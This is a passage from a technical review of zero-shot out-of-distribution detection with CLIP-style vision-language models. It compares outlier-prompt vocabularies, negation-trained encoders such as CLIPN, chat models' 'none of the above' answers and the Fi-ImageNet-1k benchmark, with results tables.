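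The highest cosine is therefore a better guide to the energy score at *T* = 0.01. Ming and colleagues found that the highest cosine did much worse than MCM on this task. Adaloglou and colleagues also found it worse, using a larger model and different outlier datasets, with an FPR95 of 45.17% compared with 35.22% for MCM. Uninformative words would therefore probably make detection worse than MCM on ImageNet, although the energy score did better than the largest softmax share on the CIFAR pair. The improvement from random dictionary words must come from something that varies from image to image.

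That something could still be unrelated to what the words mean. Suppose fog, blur or an unusual style lowers an image's cosines with all texts by the same amount, *b*. Every term in the known share then shrinks by the factor exp(−*b*/*T*), which cancels. The outlier prompts would measure how closely the image matches text in general. If fog also lowered the cosines of the 10,000 words from 0.20 to 0.17, the known share of the foggy horse would rise from 0.13 to 0.75, well above the zebra's 0.29. MCM also cancels such a shift, but it compares the known names only with one another. If this explanation is right, strings with no meaning should help too.

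### Strings such as "braxl"

Miller and colleagues tested random strings in the experiment that showed CLIP every ImageNet image twice, once with its correct class name on the list and once without. They added either 500 or 2,500 strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", to the list. In a separate version, they skipped the text encoder and added random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the class-name embeddings. The system rejected an image if its best match was one of these additions.

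They also tested other models, including SigLIP and Meta's ImageBind, which places several kinds of data in one embedding space. In the table, "wrong answers caught" is the share of the 50,000 answers given without the correct name that were removed by the additions. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the remaining right answers.

| Model | Additions | Accuracy with the correct name listed | Wrong answers caught | Precision |
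|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 62.1% | 0% | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 500 strings | 59.9% | 17.1% | 48.1% |
| CLIP | 2,500 strings | 57.3% | 29.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 2,500 vectors | 58.6% | 19.0% | 47.1% |
| ImageBind | none | 76.8% | 0% | 52.8% |
| ImageBind | 500 strings | 71.7% | 41.7% | 63.1% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 strings | 68.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 vectors | 71.9% | 33.3% | 59.0% |
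| SigLIP | none | 75.7% | 0% | 52.1% |
| SigLIP | 500 strings | 72.2% | 33.4% | 56.7% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 strings | 69.0% | 47.8% | 60.2% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 vectors | 21.1% | 95.5% | 83.9% |

With CLIP, the 2,500 strings removed 29.8% of the wrong answers and 7.6% of the right ones. The gain was larger with ImageBind, where they removed 54.3% of the wrong answers and 11.0% of the right ones. SigLIP's 83.9% precision with random vectors is misleading because precision counts only the answers that remain, and the vectors removed 72% of SigLIP's right answers along with nearly all of the wrong ones.

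The binomial argument cannot explain these results because both runs use the same images. An image has the same cosine with "braxl" whether or not its own class name is on the list, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal over the whole dataset, and a detector that only counted matches with the strings would score exactly 50% AUROC. The strings catch errors because deleting the correct name lowers the image's best cosine with the known names, and a string can then have the highest cosine. The strings set a minimum for each image that its best class name has to beat. This minimum is lower for an image that matches all text poorly, because it also matches the strings poorly. This pattern fits the explanation based on a general shift in cosines, although Miller and colleagues did not measure such a shift.

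For CLIP, the strings added little to the softmax, because most of the errors they removed had a low softmax share and a threshold would have caught many of them. In ImageBind they also removed confident errors. The effects of individual additions also varied a great deal. Some random vectors captured more images when the correct name was available than when it was missing, while the string "awy" worked unusually well with ImageBind. Miller and colleagues leave open what makes one string better than another.

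They also tried a larger list of real classes, using specific WordNet entries that share a grandparent in the hierarchy, but not a parent, with ImageNet classes. As they added more of these entries, both accuracy and the ability to screen out wrong answers got worse. They conclude that putting a whole vocabulary of nouns on the list may not be workable.

With 50,000 WordNet words, NegLabel still did better than MCM. This seems to contradict Miller and colleagues' result, but the two experiments used the added words differently. Miller and colleagues treated them as further classes the model could give as answers, so choosing one didn't reject the image. In NegLabel, similarity to an added word counts towards calling the image an outlier, but NegLabel still classifies the image using only the known names. A larger NegLabel vocabulary therefore doesn't reduce classification accuracy, though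 it can lead the detector to reject more known images.

### How much of the gain needs meaning?

On the ImageNet benchmark, the true outlier names reduced FPR95 by 29.2 points compared with MCM. Random dictionary words account for 9.2 of these points, switching to mined words added 9.3, and switching to the true names added the last 10.7. The same steps raised AUROC by 1.2, 2.2 and 2.7 points. So about two-thirds of the improvement in FPR95, and four-fifths of the improvement in AUROC, depends on which words are on the list.

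The 9.2-point gain from random words is hard to interpret because it may come partly from the change in temperature and formula, partly from the general shift in cosines, and partly from random words that do describe the outliers. Running NegLabel's own formula with 10,000 nonsense strings would help separate these effects, but Jiang and colleagues did not try it. The strings could even work better than random words, since fewer of them would happen to name things in the known images.

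Mining ranks words by how close the text encoder places them to the known names, so its gain depends on the encoder representing meaning. But it mostly requires knowledge of the known classes, because it improves the list by leaving out words that might match an image from a known class. It would work the same way if CLIP had learned nothing about the particular outliers in the test. Only the further gain from using the outliers' true names clearly depends on recognising the outlier classes.

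Newer work suggests that the prompts don't have to remain words. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with Jiang and colleagues' 10,000 words and changes their embeddings during the test, so that by the end the vectors no longer correspond to any words in the dictionary. If an image's known share is at least 0.95, the program adjusts the vectors for the known classes. If it is 0.05 or less, the program adjusts the vectors for the outlier prompts. Images in between change nothing. On the same benchmark and with the same size of CLIP model, this method reached 97.75% AUROC and 12.79% FPR95, slightly better than the true outlier names.

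The method has an advantage over a list of words because it learns from the unlabelled test images, including the outliers. A version with no outlier prompts, which adjusted only the vectors for the known classes, still reached 92.13% AUROC and 30.48% FPR95. That matches 10,000 random words in AUROC and is about four points better in FPR95. Better placement of the known classes can therefore produce as large a gain as random words do.

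Hu and colleagues argue that a class name's embedding is generally not the best point to represent the class. They prove that the best point is a weighted combination of image embeddings, so it lies in their span, while a text embedding may lie partly outside it. However, the minimum gap they derive between the two points is zero if the image embeddings span the whole embedding space, which tens of thousands of images in several hundred dimensions might well do. The theorem therefore doesn't show how far the names' embeddings are from the best points. The improvement from moving the vectors is better evidence that the names' embeddings are not the best points.

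The gain from mined words also depends on the model and the outliers. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a larger CLIP model on six outlier datasets chosen to overlap less with ImageNet's classes. NegLabel's AUROC was 89.3% with 10,000 words and 92.27% with 40,000, compared with 92.46% for MCM. Hu and colleagues used the mid-sized model and OpenOOD's near-outlier sets, and there NegLabel scored higher than MCM, with 75.18% against 60.11%.

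When CIFAR-100 supplies the known classes, mining outlier words does not improve detection of near outliers. Hu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 70.58% for NegLabel and 71.00% for MCM on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. On far outliers such as house numbers and textures, NegLabel raised the average from 76.00% to 89.68%. Fort and colleagues had reached 94.68% on CIFAR-10 alone by using the names of its ten classes, with a slightly different CLIP model. Mining is poorly suited to finding such names because it ranks words close to the known classes last, and a word such as "automobile" is close to "bus" and "pickup truck".

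## Can the model represent "none of these" without a name?

If CLIP can reject images outside the known classes, it should be able to flag a zebra without the word "zebra" or any stand-in for it. The simplest test is to put a negation in the prompt.

### "The opposite of" a bus

In an appendix, Fort and colleagues used the CIFAR-100 names both as the known classes and, with "the opposite of" in front of each name, as outlier prompts. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, AUROC was 61.37%, compared with 69.49% for the known names alone. With the two datasets swapped, AUROC was 71.89%, compared with 89.17%.

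The drop probably occurs because CLIP's text encoder places "the opposite of bus" close to "bus". A photograph of a bus then matches both prompts, which brings its known share close to 0.5. If the extra words had no effect on the embedding, every image would have a known share of exactly 0.5 and AUROC would be 50%.

Both results are above 50%, but a model could achieve this without understanding opposites. The extra words may just weaken the effect of the class name. Suppose an image of a bus has cosine 0.30 with "bus" and 0.26 with "the opposite of bus", while an image of an automobile, which fits less well, has 0.25 and 0.22 (invented figures). The gap is 0.04 for the bus and 0.03 for the automobile, so the bus gets the higher known share.

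Even a high score would not have shown that CLIP understands negation. If bus is one of the 100 known classes, a model with perfect negation would match a photograph of a bus to 99 of the 100 negated prompts, all except "not a bus". It would match an outlier to all 100. The negated prompts would therefore contribute almost the same total for both images, and nearly all of the difference between them would come from the plain names. Rejecting an image requires every negation to hold, but the known share only adds the prompts together.

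### What captions teach about "not"

Captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show. When a training batch does include "a field with no horses", CLIP has to match the image to that caption out of 32,768, and the word "field" will usually be enough. The word "no" matters only if the batch also includes a caption such as "a field with horses", which is rare in a random batch. Ignoring negation therefore adds very little to the encoder's training loss.

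A second obstacle is that CLIP's text encoder embeds each prompt separately, so "none of the above" has the same embedding whether the known classes are animals or cars. No fixed phrase can mean "nothing on this list". A user could type "neither a horse nor a deer", but a thousand ImageNet names would not fit into the short texts that CLIP accepts. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues say CLIP is also poorly suited to detectors that treat all the known classes as one class, because its strength is telling classes apart.

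### Teaching CLIP to say no

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* uses extra training to supply what the captions lack. CLIPN keeps CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and adds a copy of the text encoder for negated texts. This copy was trained for ten passes through CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. The training also uses a negated version of each caption *t*, such as "a photo without *t*".

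Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*, and $s^{no}_{ij}$ the cosine between image *i* and the negated version of caption *j*. The probability that the negated version fits better is

$$p^{no}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s^{no}_{ij}/T)}{\exp(s_{ij}/T)+\exp(s^{no}_{ij}/T)}$$

The main loss pushes this probability down for an image's own caption and up for all the other captions in the batch:

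$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log(1-p^{no}_{ii})-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{no}_{ij}$$

If a batch contains a picture of a dog and a caption about a sailing boat, the loss rewards matching the picture with "a photo without a sailing boat", which CLIP's original training never did. This training method assumes that every other caption in the batch does not describe the image, so if two pictures in a batch show dogs, each is treated as showing no dog.

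A second loss pushes each caption's embedding away from that of its negated version. Embeddings have length 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart. The loss is 2 minus the distance between the two embeddings, averaged over all pairs, and it reaches zero when the embeddings in every pair point in opposite directions.

Exact opposites would be useless for detection, however. An image's cosine with the negated text would then be $-s_{ij}$, and

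$$p^{no}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(2s_{ij}/T)}$$

which depends only on the cosine with the plain caption. The "no" text would add no information. Mismatched images and texts also still have a cosine of around 0.1, so nearly every image would count as a "yes" for every class. The main loss penalises this heavily, so the training has to settle on something short of opposites. The distance loss still helps, because average AUROC on ImageNet was 91.0% without it and 93.1% with it.

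### Two ways to decide

After training, CLIPN needs only the names of the known classes. For each name, it computes the usual softmax share $p_j$ and a "no" probability $p^{no}_j$. The researchers tried two rules for combining them.

The rule called competing-to-win looks only at the class with the highest share and flags the image if the "no" probability for that class is above one half. Agreeing-to-differ uses all the classes to calculate the probability of an extra, unknown class:

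$$p_{\text{unknown}}=1-\sum_{j}(1-p^{no}_j)\,p_j$$

It flags the image if this probability is higher than the share of every known class.

In the running example, the zebra has a share of 0.73 for "horse" and 0.27 for "deer". Suppose the "no" probabilities are 0.6 for "horse" and 0.9 for "deer". Competing-to-win flags the zebra because the "no" probability for "horse" is above 0.5. Agreeing-to-differ gives the unknown class 1 − (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27), or 0.68. This is less than the 0.73 share for "horse", so it accepts the zebra as a horse. If the "no" probability for "horse" rises to 0.8, the unknown class gets 0.83 and both rules flag the image.

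The table gives averages over the usual four outlier datasets, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes and a mid-sized CLIP model.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 74.68% | 76.22% |
| Highest cosine | 88.82% | 52.49% |
| MCM | 90.76% | 42.74% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 86.35% | 38.59% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 93.10% | 31.10% |

The comparison with MCM is not quite fair, because the CLIPN paper copies MCM's figures from Ming and colleagues, who used OpenAI's weights, while CLIPN builds on OpenCLIP. Against the highest cosine, which is a better baseline, agreeing-to-differ raises AUROC by 4.3 points and lowers FPR95 by 21. Competing-to-win also lowers FPR95 but has a worse AUROC than that baseline, so the choice of rule matters about as much as the new encoder.

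A specially trained "no" encoder did only slightly better than NegLabel with 10,000 random dictionary words, which reached 92.0% AUROC and 34.7% FPR95 with OpenAI's weights.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, CLIPN reached 88.06%, about three points above the highest cosine result with a model of the same size. Fort and colleagues had reached 94.68% using the true outlier names, again with different weights. In this case, negated class names such as "not a bus" helped much less than actual outlier names such as "automobile".

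### Did CLIP lack the knowledge before this training?

"CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection: Teaching CLIP to Say No" argues that the original CLIP has no "no" logic. It compares all the dog images in CIFAR-10 with plain and negated texts about dogs and cats. The four sets of cosine similarities overlapped heavily in the original CLIP but separated in CLIPN.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cosines for the plain "dog" and "cat" texts overlapped too. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its cosines with the different texts, so it can label every dog correctly even if the two sets of cosines overlap across the collection. A stricter test would count how many dog images match "no cat" better than "no dog".

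Still, "the opposite of" also fails, so CLIP's text encoder does not seem to turn a negated phrase into a useful negation.

CLIPN's training leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the new "no" vectors rely on information that was already in the image embeddings. If those embeddings did not distinguish horses from zebras at all, no new text vector could separate them. The training added a set of reference points on the text side, one for each known class.

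When a small classifier trained on CLIP's image features succeeds at detecting outliers, it shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that CLIP itself could use it to reject an image. Researchers can get a useful detector this way from almost any rich set of image features, so the classifier's success is too generous a standard for concluding that CLIP already knew what lies outside the known classes.

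Some methods learn the prompt instead of using negative words. In CLIPN's better version, 16 learned vectors replace phrases such as "a photo without", which raises average AUROC from 91.5% to 93.1% under agreeing-to-differ. On textures, the handwritten phrases did slightly better (92.15% against 90.93%). Lee and colleagues mention two other methods built on negative prompts, LSN and NegPrompt. A learned prompt can show that a useful direction exists in CLIP's embedding space, but not that CLIP connects that direction with the meaning of "not", because the prompt was trained to improve the score.

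### "An unrelated object"

Another option is to describe outliers in general terms. Lee and colleagues use prompts such as "an unrelated object" and "a random scene", with as many outlier prompts as known classes. With ImageNet's classes as the known ones and OpenAI's mid-sized CLIP as the model, they report an average AUROC of 92.62% and an FPR95 of 32.87%. MCM, which uses no outlier prompts, has an AUROC of about 91% and an FPR95 of about 43%.

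It is hard to attribute this gain to the generic wording. The paper includes only a few examples of its outlier prompts. According to the paper, the set follows earlier work, including NegLabel, which uses ordinary dictionary words.

The temperature is a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues set *T* to 1, where exponentiating the cosines hardly changes their relative size. With *K* known names and *M* outlier prompts, the logarithm of their score is then approximately

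$$s_{\max}-\bar{s}-\log(K+M)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the best cosine with a known name and $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine with all the prompts. The last term is the same for every image. If one of 2,000 prompts fits an image much better than before, with its cosine rising by 0.1, the average rises by only 0.00005. An image can't be drawn away from the known classes by one well-fitting phrase. The outlier prompts can still help to cancel a general shift in an image's cosines, but "an unrelated object" doesn't have to mean anything about the list to do that.

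Outlier prompts can also be too generic. Lee and colleagues took four specialised datasets of pets, food, birds and dog breeds, and added the broad category as an outlier prompt, such as "a photo of a pet" when the known classes were breeds of pet. Detection became much worse on all four. This makes sense because a photo of a beagle is also a photo of a pet, though Lee and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive. An outlier prompt must not describe the known images, and whether a phrase like "an object" does depends on the list of known classes, which the text encoder is never given.

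Lee and colleagues also tested the method's stability by adding noise and blur to the images at increasing strengths. AUROC stayed roughly level for most types but dropped more noticeably for salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots). However, they degraded the known images and the outliers together, so the test doesn't show whether a blurred horse would score lower than a sharp zebra, the kind of mistake illustrated by the horse in fog.

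Changes in wording did more damage. Lee and colleagues replaced the prompts for the known classes with synonyms and paraphrases and left the outlier prompts alone. The further the new prompts were from the originals in CLIP's text space, the more AUROC tended to fall, but the correlation was only about −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation.

### One adjective in the template

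NegLabel measured the effect of wording more directly by testing eight templates with the same method and 10,000 mined words, again with ImageNet as the known list.

| Template | AUROC, average | FPR95, average | AUROC, textures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dark photo of a ..." | 86.50% | 54.00% | 71.42% |
| "A cropped photo of a ..." | 88.28% | 47.41% | 74.41% |
| "A blurry photo of a ..." | 88.68% | 46.64% | 79.14% |
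| "A low resolution photo of a ..." | 89.89% | 42.73% | 78.33% |
| "A photo of a ..." | 91.34% | 36.78% | 80.79% |
| "A good photo of a ..." | 92.33% | 32.65% | 84.09% |
| The name alone | 93.65% | 28.34% | 86.89% |
| "The nice ..." | 94.21% | 25.40% | 90.22% |

The best and worst templates differ by 7.7 points of AUROC, more than twice the gap between NegLabel's best result and MCM. Four of the eight templates score below MCM's 90.82%. Most of the variation comes from the texture photographs, where the range is almost 19 points, compared with about 2.5 on iNaturalist's plants and animals.

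The developers suggest that outliers may resemble prompts containing words such as "dark" and "blurry", which would make them look more like known classes. That could explain the lowest scores in the table, but not why "The nice ..." beats the bare name by more than three points on textures, since "nice" has no clear connection to texture. Wording that helps classification can also hurt detection. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a ..." improved ImageNet accuracy compared with the bare name, but here it lowers AUROC by 2.3 points.

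If CLIP stably represented the boundary of the known list, one empty adjective in the prompt should not change the results this much. The table also shows that NegLabel's headline figure comes from the best of eight templates, compared on the same outlier datasets used to report that figure. Someone setting up a detector for unknown outliers couldn't choose a template this way.

### When the model can read the whole list

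Unlike CLIP, chat-style vision-language models can interpret "none of the above" in relation to the other answer options. They pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which reads the question and all the options together.

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models detect when no answer is right. They removed the correct option from 820 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from MMBench. This resembles the test in which Miller and colleagues deleted the right class name from CLIP's list.

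The main measure is dual accuracy, which credits a model for a question only if it answers the original correctly and withholds an answer when the right option is missing. Without the first requirement, a model that always refused would score perfectly. The testers also rotated the order of the options, and the model had to succeed in every order.

The three right-hand columns show dual accuracy for five of the models.

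| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | Extra option "None of the above" | Instruction to say so if all options are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM 17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 68.5% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 almost never got both versions of a question right. With one extra option and the same images, it got both right for 38.8% of the questions. Much of the original failure therefore came from a tendency to pick one of the original options, and this tendency depends on details of the format. CogVLM did well with the extra option but very badly with the instruction, while the extra option made LLaVA-NeXT 34B much worse.

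GPT-4V's dual accuracy of 56.1% is far too high to come from a habit of refusing. Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of the time, whether or not the right answer is listed, and otherwise answers the original question correctly with probability *c*. Its dual accuracy is *c*(1 − *r*)*r*, which is never more than *c*/4. For GPT-4V that limit is 20%, and rotating the options would lower it further, so its refusals do depend on whether the right answer is listed. Qwen-VL-Chat's first two scores are close to its limit of 17%.

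In another part of the benchmark, Miyai and colleagues kept the question and options but swapped in an unrelated picture, so a model that ignored the picture would do no better than the random refuser. With an instruction about irrelevant images, LLaVA-NeXT 34B got both the original and the swapped version right 72.5% of the time. Its refusals clearly depended on the image, though an unrelated picture is easier to detect than a missing option.

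These models are from 2023 and early 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The scores show how format and refusal habits can distort such a test, but they don't indicate what current models can do.

Even a correct "none of the above" may not be rejection in the sense used here. A chat model can recognise a zebra, find no "zebra" among the options and answer "none of the above" for that reason. This relies on both recognition and coverage, since the model supplies the name itself. The benchmark's scoring explicitly allows this, since it also counts an answer close to the deleted option as correct.

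Reasoning in words before answering seems to help a model recognise when no answer is valid. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) covers a different problem, in which a model compares a current picture with a demonstration and estimates how far a task has progressed. Some cases have no valid answer because the picture doesn't belong to the demonstrated task. Most models recognised these cases substantially more often when they reasoned explicitly before answering. When the demonstration was in text, models that answered directly tended to make up a progress score.

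Other researchers have tried to add the ability from outside the model or adjust it from within. *CLIP-UP* (2025) describes a lightweight add-on for chat models that detects unanswerable questions. It gives the chat model a CLIP-based measure of how well the image and text match, so the similarity scores used in outlier detection also help flag unanswerable questions.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for internal features linked to refusing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In LLaVA-1.6 7B, they selected some features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened three of the refusing features and weakened three of the answering features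 while the model read the prompt.

This improved the balance between answering and refusing when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. It helped less when the right answer was missing from the options, where discarding low-confidence answers remained competitive. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that refusal has no universal signal and depends on why the question can't be answered.

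The method may have contributed to this result. The refusing features came only from questions that the model had already marked as unanswerable, and a model that rarely notices missing options would supply few examples with missing options. But if the pattern holds in other models, success with mismatched pictures is weak evidence that a model can represent "none of these", because a model can spot a picture that has nothing to do with the question and still call a zebra a horse when "zebra" isn't an option.

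## Can a system find the right outlier names for itself?

A detector that relies on outlier names needs a source for them other than the test labels that Fort and colleagues used. Later methods take names from the image, a language model, a dictionary or the stream of test images. They differ in how much of the knowledge comes from CLIP.

### Reading names off the image

Esmaeilpour and colleagues built ZOC, which makes a new list of outlier prompts for every image. They trained its caption generator on the output of CLIP's image encoder, using MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The generator predicts a caption one word at a time, and ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position because a single good caption would supply too few candidates. ZOC uses all of these words as outlier prompts and computes its score from the known share.

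Of all these methods, ZOC comes closest to letting CLIP name an outlier itself, since the generator works only from CLIP's encoding of the image, but the generator's vocabulary comes from the captions it was trained on. For a photograph of an espresso it produces "coffee", because "espresso" is too specific for those captions. "Coffee" would be a useful prompt if espresso were an outlier, but in one test espresso was a known class, and the prompt helped give an espresso photograph a high outlier score.

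The method will keep making such mistakes because a caption for a known image describes the known class, so the generator proposes synonyms and broader terms that compete with the correct name. With 20 known classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, ZOC still raised AUROC from 80.4% to 84.6%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its average AUROC is 81.8% and its FPR95 is 85.2%, far worse than MCM. This is probably the espresso problem on a larger scale, since many ImageNet classes are specific breeds and species that a caption generator will usually call "dog" or "bird".

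### Asking a language model

A language model can propose outlier names before any test image arrives. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave GPT-3.5 the known class names and asked it for others. Their method, EOE, has one prompt for each of three kinds of outlier. For far outliers, the language model sorts the known classes into broad categories and lists things that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them. For near outliers, it names a few look-alikes of each known class. For fine-grained outliers, such as bird species missing from a set of known bird classes, it lists more members of the same group.

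Cao and colleagues don't expect the language model to guess the true names, and detection often works without them. In one test, the ten known classes included "warplane" and "container ship", and GPT-3.5 proposed "submarine". Photographs of steam locomotives matched "submarine" better than any known class, so the detector flagged them as outliers.

EOE also changes the score. If $p_i$ is the softmax share of prompt *i* among all the prompts, the score is

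$$\max_{i\,\in\,\text{known}} p_i\;-\;\beta\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outlier prompts}} p_k$$

with β = 0.25. The subtraction matters because the published formula has no temperature, which is the same as setting *T* = 1, where one well-fitting prompt hardly changes the total. The subtracted term responds to that prompt directly: raising its cosine from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by about 3% if the best known cosine is 0.28.

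On ImageNet, EOE reduced FPR95 from 42.8% to 30.1%. With the same names but no subtraction (β = 0), it reached only 37.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the subtraction, which itself requires the names.

In EOE, the language model supplies the knowledge of what else exists, and CLIP only has to match images to the proposed names. The user also needs some idea of what kind of outlier will turn up in order to choose among the three prompts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the far-outlier prompt still beats MCM in most cases when they use it for every kind of outlier.

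### Combining adjectives with general nouns

Enlarging the dictionary can improve outlier detection, but only up to a point. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, tested this with NegLabel, which keeps the dictionary words farthest from the known names. FPR95 fell from 43.0% with a list of 17,000 words to 25.4% with WordNet's 70,000, but rose to 29.2% with 121,000 words and 32.1% with 319,000. Chen and colleagues blame synonyms, which add little, and rare words, which CLIP can't match to anything. The longer lists probably contain more of the true outlier names, so including those names in the dictionary is not enough to improve detection.

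The CSP method builds phrases instead of looking for more words. It joins adjectives from WordNet to 14 general nouns, such as "creature", "item", "place" and "pattern", and then applies NegLabel's selection to the enlarged pool. If "peacock" is missing from the vocabulary, "white creature" may still match a photograph of a white peacock. The phrase covers many classes that share a property, so the system doesn't have to identify the animal. This is closer to simply rejecting the known classes, although the phrase still describes what the picture shows.

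CSP reduced NegLabel's FPR95 from 25.4% to 17.5%. With the same set of prompt templates, replacing plain adjectives with adjective-noun phrases lowered FPR95 from 24.4% to 17.7%. About four-fifths of that improvement came from the texture photographs, where FPR95 dropped from 47.4% to 25.8%.

The choice of nouns may explain some of this. One of the 14 is "pattern", and a phrase such as "striped pattern" comes close to naming a texture. Eight others, including "landscape", "scene" and "vista", describe places, and two of the benchmark's four outlier datasets are scenes. Someone who knew the benchmark would have picked similar words. But Chen and colleagues report large improvements with many other sets of nouns, so the method doesn't depend on this exact list. On iNaturalist's plants, which share many visual properties, the phrases made no useful difference.

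### Checking the words against pictures

NegLabel chooses words by comparing them with the known class names, but CLIP was trained to compare text with images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* shows that a word far from every known name can still lie close to an image of a known class. For example, a photograph of a triceratops matched the dictionary entry "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own class name.

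The paper's method, InterNeg, filters out such words using 16 example images per known class. It averages the image embeddings of each class and measures the distance from this average to the class name. A dictionary word qualifies only if it is farther from every class's average than that class's name is. InterNeg then adds up these differences in distance over all the classes, ranks the qualifying words by the total, and keeps 2,000.

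This more careful selection reduced FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%. In a second step, InterNeg treats any test image that scores below 0.35 as a confident outlier, searches for an invented word whose text embedding lies as close as possible to that image, and adds the new embedding to the outlier prompts. FPR95 fell to 14.0% with both steps, and was 14.8% when the second step was used with NegLabel's original words.

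The second step gets its coverage from the outliers themselves. The dictionary words have to catch some early outliers, which then help catch similar ones later. This is useful in practice, but it gives little evidence of which outliers CLIP or a dictionary could cover in advance. The invented words also have no human-readable meaning. Hu and colleagues got a similar benefit from the outliers by moving the prompt embeddings during the test.

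The table compares the methods using the mid-sized CLIP model, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known list. Each figure is an average over the usual four outlier datasets.

| Method | Where the outlier prompts come from | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | none | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| ZOC | a caption generator, for each image | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| EOE | a language model | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| NegLabel | WordNet | 94.2% | 25.4% |
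| InterNeg, selection only | WordNet, filtered with known images | 94.6% | 24.1% |
| CSP | WordNet, with 14 nouns that people chose | 95.8% | 17.5% |
| InterNeg, complete | the same filtered words, plus test images | 97.4% | 14.0% |
| Oracle vocabulary | the test labels | 96.9% | 14.7% |

CSP comes within three points of the true names without seeing any test images, so coverage looks nearly solved on this benchmark. But the benchmark's outliers are mostly plants, scenes and textures, which dictionary words can describe without naming anything close to a known class.

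### A test made from ImageNet's own mistakes

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for harder outliers in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and assigned no ImageNet class to 2,597 of them. Its annotators marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain, but did not say what any of them showed.

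The new annotators had five kinds of evidence for each image:

- a description by GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators judged every image separately. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict. An image counted as an outlier only if it contained no object from any ImageNet class and the annotators could name what it showed.

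They accepted 655 images from 522 classes. Another 962 contained a known class, and 980 were too ambiguous to decide. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 contained one.

In 358 of the 655 outliers, the object is closely related to the class on the original label. For example, a tayra was labelled "weasel", and a diesel locomotive was labelled "electric locomotive". Other errors are cruder, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

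The known and outlier images went through the same collection process, so a detector can't rely much on differences in style between two datasets. The outliers are also hard because each had already passed as a member of a known class when people checked the images for ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, each with 21 scoring methods, and even the best combination accepted 64.4% of the outliers.

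### One score, different vocabularies

The main experiment used eight vision-language models without further training. For NegLabel, Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the known share at *T* = 0.01 and changed only the outlier prompts. They compared 5,000 words mined from WordNet with a new vocabulary of "siblings". For each known class, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 names at the same level of detail that people could easily confuse with it. The examples in the instructions were "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd" and "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine". After they removed duplicates and known names, about 19,600 siblings remained.

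The table gives FPR95 for each model and vocabulary.

| Model | No outlier prompts | WordNet | EOE | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 21.5% |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 15.1% |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
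| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8% | 74.0% | 66.6% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 77.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

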